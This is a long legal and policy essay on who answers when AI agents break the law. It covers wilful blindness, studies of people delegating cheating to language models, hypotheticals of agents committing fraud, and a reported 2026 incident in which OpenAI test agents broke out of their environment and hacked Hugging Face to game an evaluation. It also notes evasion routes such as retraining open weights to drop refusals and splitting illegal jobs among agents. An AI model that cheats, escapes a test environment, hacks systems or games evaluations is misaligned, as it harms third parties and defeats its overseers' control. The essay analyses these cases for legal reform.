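A manager who deliberately avoids learning the facts can still be found to have known them, under the doctrine of wilful blindness. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), the US Supreme Court held that the defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and must take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. The defendant had copied a rival's deep fryer, then asked a lawyer to check whether its product infringed any patents, but did not tell him about the copying. It was a civil patent case, but the court took the test from criminal law.

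A factory manager who suspected dumping and switched off the flow reports would meet both parts of the test. One who trusted the agent and never installed sensors would not, because the doctrine requires a real suspicion. The court also refused to treat indifference to a known risk as knowledge.

Where a crime requires knowledge, deployers have an incentive not to test their agents, because a company that runs no tests may be legally safer than one that tests its agent, finds a problem and does too little about it. But if recklessness or negligence is enough to convict, prosecutors can use the lack of testing as evidence.

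### What people do when a machine can cheat for them

*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan, Rilla and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) reports 13 studies, with more than 8,000 participants, that tested whether people take advantage of vague instructions. In the main game, participants earned more for reporting higher die rolls, so they could earn more by lying. Some reported the rolls themselves, while others had a program do it. Those using a program could write a rule for each possible roll, choose honest or dishonest examples for the program to learn from, or set its goal somewhere between accuracy and profit.

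| Who reported the rolls | Participants who stayed honest |
|---|---|
| The participant | about 95% |
| A program following the participant's rules | about 75% |
| A program trained on examples the participant chose | about half |
| A program given a goal by the participant | 12–16% |

Participants using the goal setting did not have to ask the program to lie, and few stayed honest. The results were similar whether participants had to use the program or could choose to.

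In later studies, participants wrote instructions in their own words for either a person or a language model. They did not consistently request more cheating from machines than from people. But human agents carried out fewer than half of the requests for full cheating, while models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta carried out most of them. Explicitly forbidding cheating in that particular task reduced the models' cheating but usually did not end it. Those models date from 2023 and 2024, so their compliance rates may not hold for current models, though the findings about people should last longer.

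Earlier experiments found similar behaviour when people delegated to other people. In *Self-Interest through Delegation* (Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, 2010), participants who had to hire an agent to divide money between themselves and a stranger left the stranger with much less, often nothing, than participants who divided it themselves. Those who hired agents moved towards ones who shared little, so they never had to make the selfish choice in person.

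Delegating also reduced the delegator's punishment. In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) let one player either choose between a fair and an unfair split of money or pass the choice to a second player. The players who lost out could then pay to punish the others. When the second player chose the unfair split, they punished mainly that player rather than the one who had delegated the choice.

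### From die rolls to companies

In the die-roll game, lying was the only way to earn more than the honest amount. A participant who set the goal to profit probably knew what the program would do, so the vague setting would not have reduced their guilt if a court knew what they were thinking. But it let them cheat without telling the program to lie, so a prosecutor would have no such instruction to show a jury.

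The game is much weaker evidence of how often companies would do this. Participants played alone for small sums and risked no punishment. A company has more to gain, but it also has lawyers, auditors and employees who may report it. A business can also often meet a profit target honestly, so setting one reveals less about its intentions.

Still, companies have produced the same result with human staff. The American bank Wells Fargo set sales targets that many employees met by opening accounts their customers had not asked for, and in 2020 it paid $3 billion to settle criminal and civil investigations. The employees could describe the pressure from their managers. An agent given the same target could not testify about what its managers privately expected, although its logs might include what they told it.

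### Why prosecutors may struggle

*Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter* (Peterson and Nolette, 2025) argues that agents will commit crimes for which prosecutors cannot easily convict anyone. In its main example, a struggling hospital tells an AI agent to maximise its receipts without breaking the law. After some months, the agent concludes that the hospital needs more money to survive and starts billing the government for more expensive treatments than patients received. Health care fraud carries up to ten years in prison, but only for someone who acts "knowingly and willfully".

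The hospital's staff were at worst negligent, and this crime requires more than negligence. Courts also hesitate to imprison people for acts they neither knew of nor took part in, since that may violate the constitutional right to due process. The hospital itself can be guilty only if an employee had the necessary intent. Peterson and Nolette doubt that anyone could establish what the agent intended, even if a court treated it as an employee. They expect these difficulties to deter "all but the most aggressive prosecutors".

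Peterson and Nolette work for Wiley Rein, a law firm that defends companies, and their example favours the defence because the hospital told its agent to obey the law and apparently noticed nothing. If a real hospital's accountants saw the average bill jump without any change in the patients, and managers kept the money, the managers could hardly deny knowledge for long. The hospital would also face the False Claims Act, a civil law that covers reckless disregard of the truth and triples the government's damages. Peterson and Nolette accept that such civil claims can fill part of the gap, and they expect juries' views of what counts as "knowingly" to change as agents become familiar.

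*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) extends the problem to crimes in the physical world. An AI agent with a credit card can hire people through freelance platforms, and each may do one harmless-looking part of a crime without knowing the whole plan. RentAHuman is a site built for agents to hire people, and one listing there asked for somebody to bring a cold Pepsi to a club in Barcelona. When a mastermind uses unwitting helpers, the innocent agent principle in criminal law treats the helpers as not guilty and the mastermind as the one who committed the crime, so if the mastermind is software, there is nobody to convict.

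Krook describes three situations, only one of which reveals a real gap in the law. A user who orders a team of agents to commit a crime acts purposely, no matter how many people the agents hire. An anonymous user is hard to find, but the same is true of anonymous human criminals. The gap arises when a user asks for something lawful and the agent chooses a criminal way to do it.

Krook's real-life example is Jaswant Singh Chail, who told a chatbot companion in 2021 that he planned to assassinate Queen Elizabeth II. The chatbot called the plan "very wise". Police arrested Chail, who had a crossbow, before he could carry out the plan, and a court sentenced him in 2023. A human friend who had sent the same messages as the chatbot would probably have been guilty of encouraging the crime. The software could not be guilty, and nobody at the company behind it seems to have known of the conversation.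 The crime still did not go wholly unpunished, because Chail was punished for his own part.

### Are recklessness and corporate crime enough?

Recklessness seems to offer an answer to Peterson and Nolette. A company that releases an agent it knows to be dangerous has consciously taken a risk, and it shouldn't matter whether the company knew which crime would follow. Companies have been convicted on a lower standard of fault. In 2020 the Californian utility Pacific Gas and Electric pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter, which in California requires only criminal negligence, because its poorly maintained equipment had started a wildfire in 2018. Nobody at the company wanted a fire, and prosecutors charged no individual.

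This reply works for deaths, fires and polluted rivers, where the law punishes serious enough carelessness, but not for fraud or hacking, where the statutes usually require more than carelessness. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal hacking law that Amazon invoked against Perplexity, punishes reckless damage only if the defendant first accessed the computer intentionally and without authorisation.

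Earlier hacks by AI agents are better evidence that a deployer was reckless than that it knew its own agents would hack somebody. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer quoted in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026), argues that only the first company whose agents hacked somebody could say it did not know they were capable of it. But knowing that something can happen is different from being practically certain that it will. Suppose one test in 100 ends in a break-in. A company that runs 500 tests can be more than 99% sure of at least one break-in, yet each test will probably be harmless. Criminal courts usually ask what the defendant knew about the particular act, so a brewery that knows a few of its million bottles will burst does not knowingly injure its customers.

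### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 about 700 of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for roughly two and a half days. OpenAI was testing their cybersecurity skills in what was supposed to be an isolated environment. Hugging Face concluded that the agents were trying to get the answers to the test, while the independent evaluator METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how it was scored. Either way, the agents chose a criminal way to reach their goal, much like the factory agent with its cost target.

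OpenAI calls the Hugging Face hack "misaligned model activity" (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The term describes agents acting against the company's instructions or goals, so using it amounts to denying that anyone at OpenAI intended the attack. The company also says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it days later. Nobody has produced evidence that an employee ordered or wanted the attack.

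Conduct that would look criminal if an employee did it may go uncharged when an agent does it. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that the published reports would read like an indictment containing a confession if "OpenAI employee" replaced "AI agent". Leonard Bailey, who used to lead a cybersecurity unit at the Justice Department, would still not bring a charge under the current federal hacking law. The department's policy requires prosecutors to prove that the defendant was aware of the facts that made the access unauthorised.

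In the Perplexity case, the Ninth Circuit treated the software as a tool and its user as the one who accessed Amazon. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI was running the agents for its own purposes, not for a customer. The court's reasoning would therefore help attribute the access to OpenAI, but it would not show that the access was intentional.

### What California has to prove

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, avoided most of this difficulty by filing a civil suit against two OpenAI entities on November 16, 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", alleging that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about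 its safeguards. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the company had told the state about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and it does not require a guilty mind. A practice counts as fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public, regardless of intent. The state would have to prove knowledge only if it argued that a practice was unlawful because it broke another statute that requires knowledge, such as a hacking law. The claim about misleading safety promises is the most conventional part of the case, since people, not agents, made those promises.

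Public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights the whole community shares, does not require criminal intent either, but knowledge can matter. In 2017 a California appeals court held paint companies liable for a nuisance because they had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing the danger. That may be why the complaint's opening accuses OpenAI of "knowingly" developing advanced models without adequate safeguards. It is much easier to prove that a company knew a precaution was missing than that it knew of an attack.

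The complaint also alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack. The difference could decide the verdict in a criminal case, because ignoring a warning is at least reckless and missing one is at most negligent. In a civil suit under these laws, the state does not have to choose between the two.

The easier case carries a milder penalty, and nobody would go to prison. The state wants a court order making OpenAI change its practices, the return of money and profits, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two defendants, the fines would total $400,000. Courts can count violations in other ways, such as by the number of people misled, so the total could be far higher.

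OpenAI says the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has found. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports OpenAI's list of responses, which includes stronger safeguards and two published reports on the attack, one of them independent. Other labs have disclosed intrusions by their own agents, so the complaint is fair, but those disclosures also make it harder for any lab to say in future that it could not have expected such an intrusion.

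On September 29, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer crime statute, which requires that the defendant "knowingly" accessed a system without permission. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the complaint also relies on the state law, in force since January, that rules out the defence that an AI acted autonomously. OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit.

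The new California law blocks one defence, but it doesn't obviously prove the plaintiff's case. OpenAI could accept that it is responsible for what its agents did and still argue that it did not knowingly access anything. If a court rejects that argument, the law will have closed much of the gap for civil claims in the state, but if the court accepts it, the law will make little difference wherever a statute requires knowledge.

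### Criminal inquiries

No prosecutor appears to have charged an AI company over an agent's intrusion. By late September the FBI had announced no investigation, according to ABC News' *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (2026). The FBI's director, Kash Patel, suggested that the bureau would concentrate on people who build models to commit crimes. That would exclude almost every deployer with a lawful business, however reckless. Attorney General Todd Blanche said more broadly that the Justice Department would investigate anyone associated with AI who broke criminal law.

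Other governments may go further. Associated Press' *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026) reports that, after an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government health site in a separate incident, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an inquiry would examine whether the company could face criminal charges. In November, Radar Digital's *Arizona investigates OpenAI over suspicion involving AI agents* (2026) described a criminal investigation in Arizona into whether agents from OpenAI and other companies had got into banks. Radar Digital is a small outlet, and the investigation may not lead to charges.

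The Hugging Face attack is poor evidence of exploitation, since OpenAI gained nothing obvious from it and drew lawsuits and political scrutiny. The companies' next actions will be more informative. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told lawmakers that AI labs were asking for a "liability exemption", which he opposed. Such lobbying would belong on the fourth rung of the ladder of evidence, but in that remark he didn't name a company or say what the exemption would cover.

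## Which legal repairs work, and what do they leave open?

Most repairs cover one activity. California created a traffic-violation notice for driverless cars, American statutes attribute a program's purchases to its user, and EU market law judges an order by its effects. Broader repairs apply to autonomous agents of any kind. Some bar the deployer from blaming the machine, while others judge the deployer's care instead of anyone's intention, hold the producer liable without fault, or require the agent to obey the law.

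### Forbidding the deployer to blame the machine

A nonprofit invoked California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The law applies to anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff. Under Section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, such a defendant may not argue "that the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff".

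California's AB 316 bars a defence that hardly anyone had tried. The final analysis of the bill, the California State Assembly's *AB 316* (2025), calls it "largely preemptive" and says no court had tested the defence. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025) reports no known case of a defendant succeeding with it. Its only example of an attempt, taken from a news report, is the "separate legal entity" argument attributed to Air Canada, which the airline may never have made.

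The industry groups TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce feared that courts would read the bill as excluding all evidence of how an AI system behaved. In September 2025 the Senate amended it to preserve every other defence, including evidence on causation, foreseeability and the fault of others.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316* (2025) illustrates the bill with a hypothetical company that sells navigation software for driverless cars without properly testing it on construction zones. A car misreads an unmarked road closure, accelerates and injures a pedestrian. Under the bill, the company can't argue that the software chose to accelerate, but it can argue that the carmaker was partly at fault for leaving out a manual override. If the company had tested the software carefully, the pedestrian would probably lose a negligence claim, as before the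 bill. The analysis therefore rejects TechNet's complaint that the bill imposes strict liability, saying it only removes a "theoretical defense" that was unlikely to succeed anyway.

A deployer can revive much of that defence by arguing that nobody could have foreseen what the agent did, instead of arguing that the agent acted by itself. The Assembly's final analysis still described the bill as an attempt to foreclose the foreseeability argument, but the amended text expressly allows evidence on foreseeability. Courts will have to decide how far the argument is allowed.

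*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for a legal registry of AI agents, argues that deployers ought to know agents can exceed their instructions, now that such incidents have been published. An agent's unpredictability then becomes part of the foreseeable risk, which is a good reason to hold deployers to a strict standard.

Some plaintiffs already base accusations on agents' autonomy. In November 2026 four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under California's Unfair Competition Law. Their complaint, Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), describes cyberattacks by agents "acting without human control" and alleges that the companies know they cannot reliably control their systems.

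AB 316 has a more basic limit, which is that it only bars a defence, while many assumptions about human actors are built into what the plaintiff must prove. Mark Walters lost his defamation case against OpenAI partly because he could not show that anyone there knew the statement about him was false, so OpenAI didn't need to blame ChatGPT. The privacy committee asked how claims that require intent, such as fraud and discrimination, would work when an AI causes the harm. It also asked whether the owner of a rogue agent might argue that the agent had acted outside its duties, as employers sometimes argue about employees. The bill answers neither question.

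No court appears to have ruled on AB 316 yet. Pending cases suggest the arguments will be about causation, which the law leaves open. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI, alleging that its model had fuelled a man's violent breakdown. A lawyer not involved in the case called the causal link "very attenuated" (Daily Journal, *Lawsuit claims OpenAI model fueled man's violent breakdown*, 2026).

Utah's version dates from 2024 and covers less. Under the current text in the Utah Code's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a business accused of breaking the state's consumer laws can't defend itself by saying that generative AI "made the violative statement" or "undertook the violative act". The chapter defines generative AI as a system that simulates conversation with consumers, so it covers an airline's chatbot but not a trading program or, in most respects, a driverless car.

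Utah has since extended the idea to other areas of law. The Utah Legislature's *S.B. 256* bars the same excuse in libel and slander cases, though a public figure like Walters would still have to prove a guilty state of mind. In criminal law, Section 76-2-107 of the Utah Code (2024) allows a conviction if a person "intentionally prompts or otherwise causes" generative AI to commit an offence. That covers a factory manager who orders an agent to dump waste, but it doesn't clearly cover one who sets an impossible cost target, because the prosecutor seems to have to prove intention.

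Bars of this kind remove the presumption that a human performed the act. They leave the presumption about state of mind almost untouched.

### Judging care instead of intention

Ayres and Balkin propose objective standards, under which liability would depend on whether the people who designed, trained and deployed a program had taken reasonable care against its risks, whatever anybody intended. In a Law Commission hypothetical, a system lied to investors while nobody at the company read its messages. It would be hopeless to prove that somebody knew of each lie, but easy to prove that a careful company would have read some of the messages.

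Ayres and Balkin would also let care count in the deployer's favour. In copyright, they suggest treating a developer's practices as fair use if the developer has put enough effort into reducing the risk of infringement. A court would then examine those efforts once instead of judging every output. They compare this to a safe harbour, a set of precautions that protects whoever takes them.

A deployer can evade a duty of care by meeting it only on paper, running the expected tests and filing the results, and then keep whatever the agent earns. A trading firm that tested its agent honestly would also keep the profit if the agent later learned to spoof. The claimant also has to identify the missing precaution, usually without access to the system, and Walters could not identify one.

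Gervais and Nay would keep intention as a legal requirement and look for it in the agent's behaviour. They propose factors for deciding when a court should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose, and support their case partly with experimental evidence that agents persist with goals and form strategies. This approach suits an agent that writes to competitors proposing a common price, since its messages are evidence of a plan. It works less well for a program that learned by trial and error, which may leave no written evidence of a plan. A rule that relies on an agent's records also gives deployers a reason to keep fewer of them, unless the law requires them.

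### Making the producer pay without fault

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. It replaces a 1985 directive and expressly counts software as a product, including AI, whether or not the customer installs it. The victim must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but does not have to prove anyone's carelessness or knowledge. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the company refuses. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the court can also presume a defect or a causal link that the victim has shown to be likely.

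These rules remove the need for a blameworthy human and also cover systems that change after sale. Blycha and colleagues note that a court must consider a product's ability to keep learning when deciding whether the product is defective. A producer can normally escape liability for a defect that arose after sale, but not if the defect came from software updates under the producer's control.

The directive's limits matter more for deployers than for producers. It covers death, injury, and damage to private property and data, and only individuals can claim. It does not cover purely financial loss, so Air Canada's customer, tenants who paid inflated rents and traders fooled by decoy orders would get nothing from it. It holds the product's maker liable, with importers and some sellers as substitutes. A company that builds and runs its own robotaxis can't escape liability, but one that buys an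 agent and puts it to work usually isn't liable unless it substantially modifies the agent. Producers in many countries can also defend themselves by arguing that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, so liability can again depend on what was foreseeable.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second measure, the AI Liability Directive, to help victims sue deployers for negligence. It would have let judges order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and presume that a proven breach of duty had caused the system's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement. Negligence claims against deployers therefore still depend on each country's law and rules of proof.

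American courts haven't decided whether a chatbot is a product. In 2025, a federal judge let defective design claims against the chatbot company Character Technologies proceed without deciding that question, and the parties then settled, according to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*. The question may come up next in San Francisco, where a court coordinated twelve lawsuits over ChatGPT in February 2026. The plaintiffs allege that the chatbot reinforced delusions and encouraged suicidal thoughts, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026).

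Legislatures could extend strict liability to deployers, which would close the largest gap in the European scheme. Blycha and colleagues warn that companies may then avoid agents altogether unless they can track and insure what the agents do. Under any liability rule, victims can recover only what the company and its insurers have. According to Platkin LLP's complaint, Anthropic told investors in November 2026 that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

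### Putting the duty on the agent

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe et al., 2025) proposes that the law impose duties on agents themselves, without giving them the rights of a person. It argues that agents in high-stakes settings, such as government, should be designed to refuse illegal acts even when the people they serve request them. Earlier scholars had imagined "hard-coding" a few rules into software. Language models can read statutes and reason about them, so an agent could follow a much larger body of law.

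Having agents refuse illegal commands removes the presumption that a command needs a human to obey it. It also works before the harm happens, which matters most when prosecutors can't hold anyone responsible for a crime. If a hospital's billing agent refused to overcharge the government, there would be no fraud to prosecute.

But that invented hospital had already told its agent to obey the law, and in the die-roll experiments such instructions often failed with older models. O'Keefe and the other proponents want law-following built into the agent's design, not just given as an instruction, but someone would still have to check that the design worked.

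Unclear law is a harder problem. Uber had a legal theory for testing its cars in San Francisco without a permit, and Zoox had one for leaving out the brake pedal. A law-following agent at either company would probably have accepted the company's theory. An agent built to refuse in every doubtful case would not have, but few companies would want one. Many laws also depend on state of mind. An agent that must not "knowingly" deceive customers needs some account of what it knows, which courts also have difficulty providing.

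A duty also needs someone to answer for its breach. Shruti Rajagopalan, in a 2026 paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), observes that nonhuman legal persons, from Roman corporate bodies to Hindu idols, have always acted through human officeholders. Authorities could find, question, prosecute and replace those people. Some AI agents have no such person behind them. Rajagopalan concludes that this is an enforcement problem, which making agents legal persons would not solve. Imposing duties on agents without making them legal persons will likewise work only if a developer or deployer pays when an agent breaches a duty.

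The simplest way around the proposal is to use a different agent. A deployer could take a model with downloadable weights and train it not to refuse illegal tasks, or divide an illegal job among several agents so that each receives only a harmless part.

### How large a penalty has to be

Almost every repair finally depends on a penalty. If breaking a rule brings a deployer a gain g, and it pays a penalty S with probability p, the penalty deters only if

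pS > g

A Utah consumer law requires a business to disclose that its chatbot is not human when a customer clearly asks. The maximum fine is $2,500 per violation. If a business gained $10 from each violation, that fine would deter it only if the state punished more than one violation in 250.

The formula has no term for wealth. Phil Ting expected rich companies to ignore traffic fines, but a poor driver would also ignore fines that were small or rare enough. A company's size matters mainly because it can change p, the probability of punishment. Police can write only so many tickets, so each violation becomes less likely to be punished as a fleet grows.

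The following example uses invented numbers. Each robotaxi makes one illegal stop a day to drop off a passenger, which saves the company $2 in time. Police ticket 1,000 of these stops a year, however many cars there are. The city considers three penalties:

- a flat fine of $300 per ticket
- a fine of $3 per ticket for every car in the fleet
- a 30-day suspension of the company's permit, which costs it $50 per car per day and which the regulator has a 10% chance of imposing in any year

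| Invented example, per year | 100 cars | 1,000 cars |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal stops | 36,500 | 365,000 |
| Company's gain | $73,000 | $730,000 |
| Chance of a ticket per stop | 2.7% | 0.27% |
| Cost of flat fines | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| Cost of fines scaled to the fleet | $300,000 | $3,000,000 |
| Expected cost of suspension | $15,000 | $150,000 |

The flat fine deters the small company, which would pay about four times what it gains. The large company would pay less than half of what it gains, so it has a reason to continue. Scaling the fine to fleet size removes this difference, because the fine rises exactly as fast as the chance of a ticket falls.

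The threat of suspension deters neither company here. It would work only if each company expected at least a 49% chance of suspension in any year, and few regulators would suspend 1,000 taxis for illegal parking. The threat is more believable for dangerous conduct, or where the regulator can restrict a fleet instead of shutting it down, as California's now can.

The large company could avoid the scaled fine by dividing its cars among ten subsidiaries with 100 cars each, as the New York taxi owner in the 1966 case did with his fleet. Every ticket would then cost $300 again. To prevent this, the city would have to count all the cars under common ownership, or all those running the same software.

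Raising p may be the better remedy. Robotaxis record nearly everything they do, so a duty to report every illegal stop could bring p close to 1, and a fine of just over $2 would then be enough. This works only if the company reports honestly, so the penalty for hiding a violation has to be far larger than the fine for the violation itself.

The formula also assumes that the deployer knows what its agent gains and calculates whether breaking the law is worthwhile. A company whose agent breaks the law by accident makes no such calculation, so a penalty helps only by giving it a reason to look for faults. Kolt doubts that incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work well on agents that act at great speed and scale and whose decisions nobody can interpret.

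### When the machine is safer than the human

A penalty can also be too high. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, told legislators that AB 316 would discourage investment and innovation. That argument is weak against AB 316, which does not change the grounds for liability, but it is stronger against heavier penalties if the machine is safer than the person it replaces.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that human taxi drivers injure four people per million miles and robotaxis injure one, and that each injury costs $200,000. Under strict liability, a robotaxi company pays for every injury, whether or not it was at fault, which comes to 20 cents a mile. Taxi companies that pay only when the driver was careless, say in half of the cases, pay 40 cents a mile, so the safer service still pays less.

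The result reverses if juries punish robotaxi companies with damages of five times the harm. The cost then rises to $1 a mile, and fares rise with it. Higher fares lead some passengers to switch back to human drivers, which causes three more injuries for every million miles switched.

Suspensions can do the same damage. If the 1,000 cars in the earlier example each drove 100 miles a day, a 30-day suspension would remove three million miles of driving. That would cause nine extra injuries if human taxis took over all the trips, and fewer if some passengers took the bus or stayed at home. The stops being punished may have hurt nobody. The order that took Waymo off California's freeways is easier to defend, because driving into closed construction lanes was itself dangerous, and the order left the cars running on ordinary streets.
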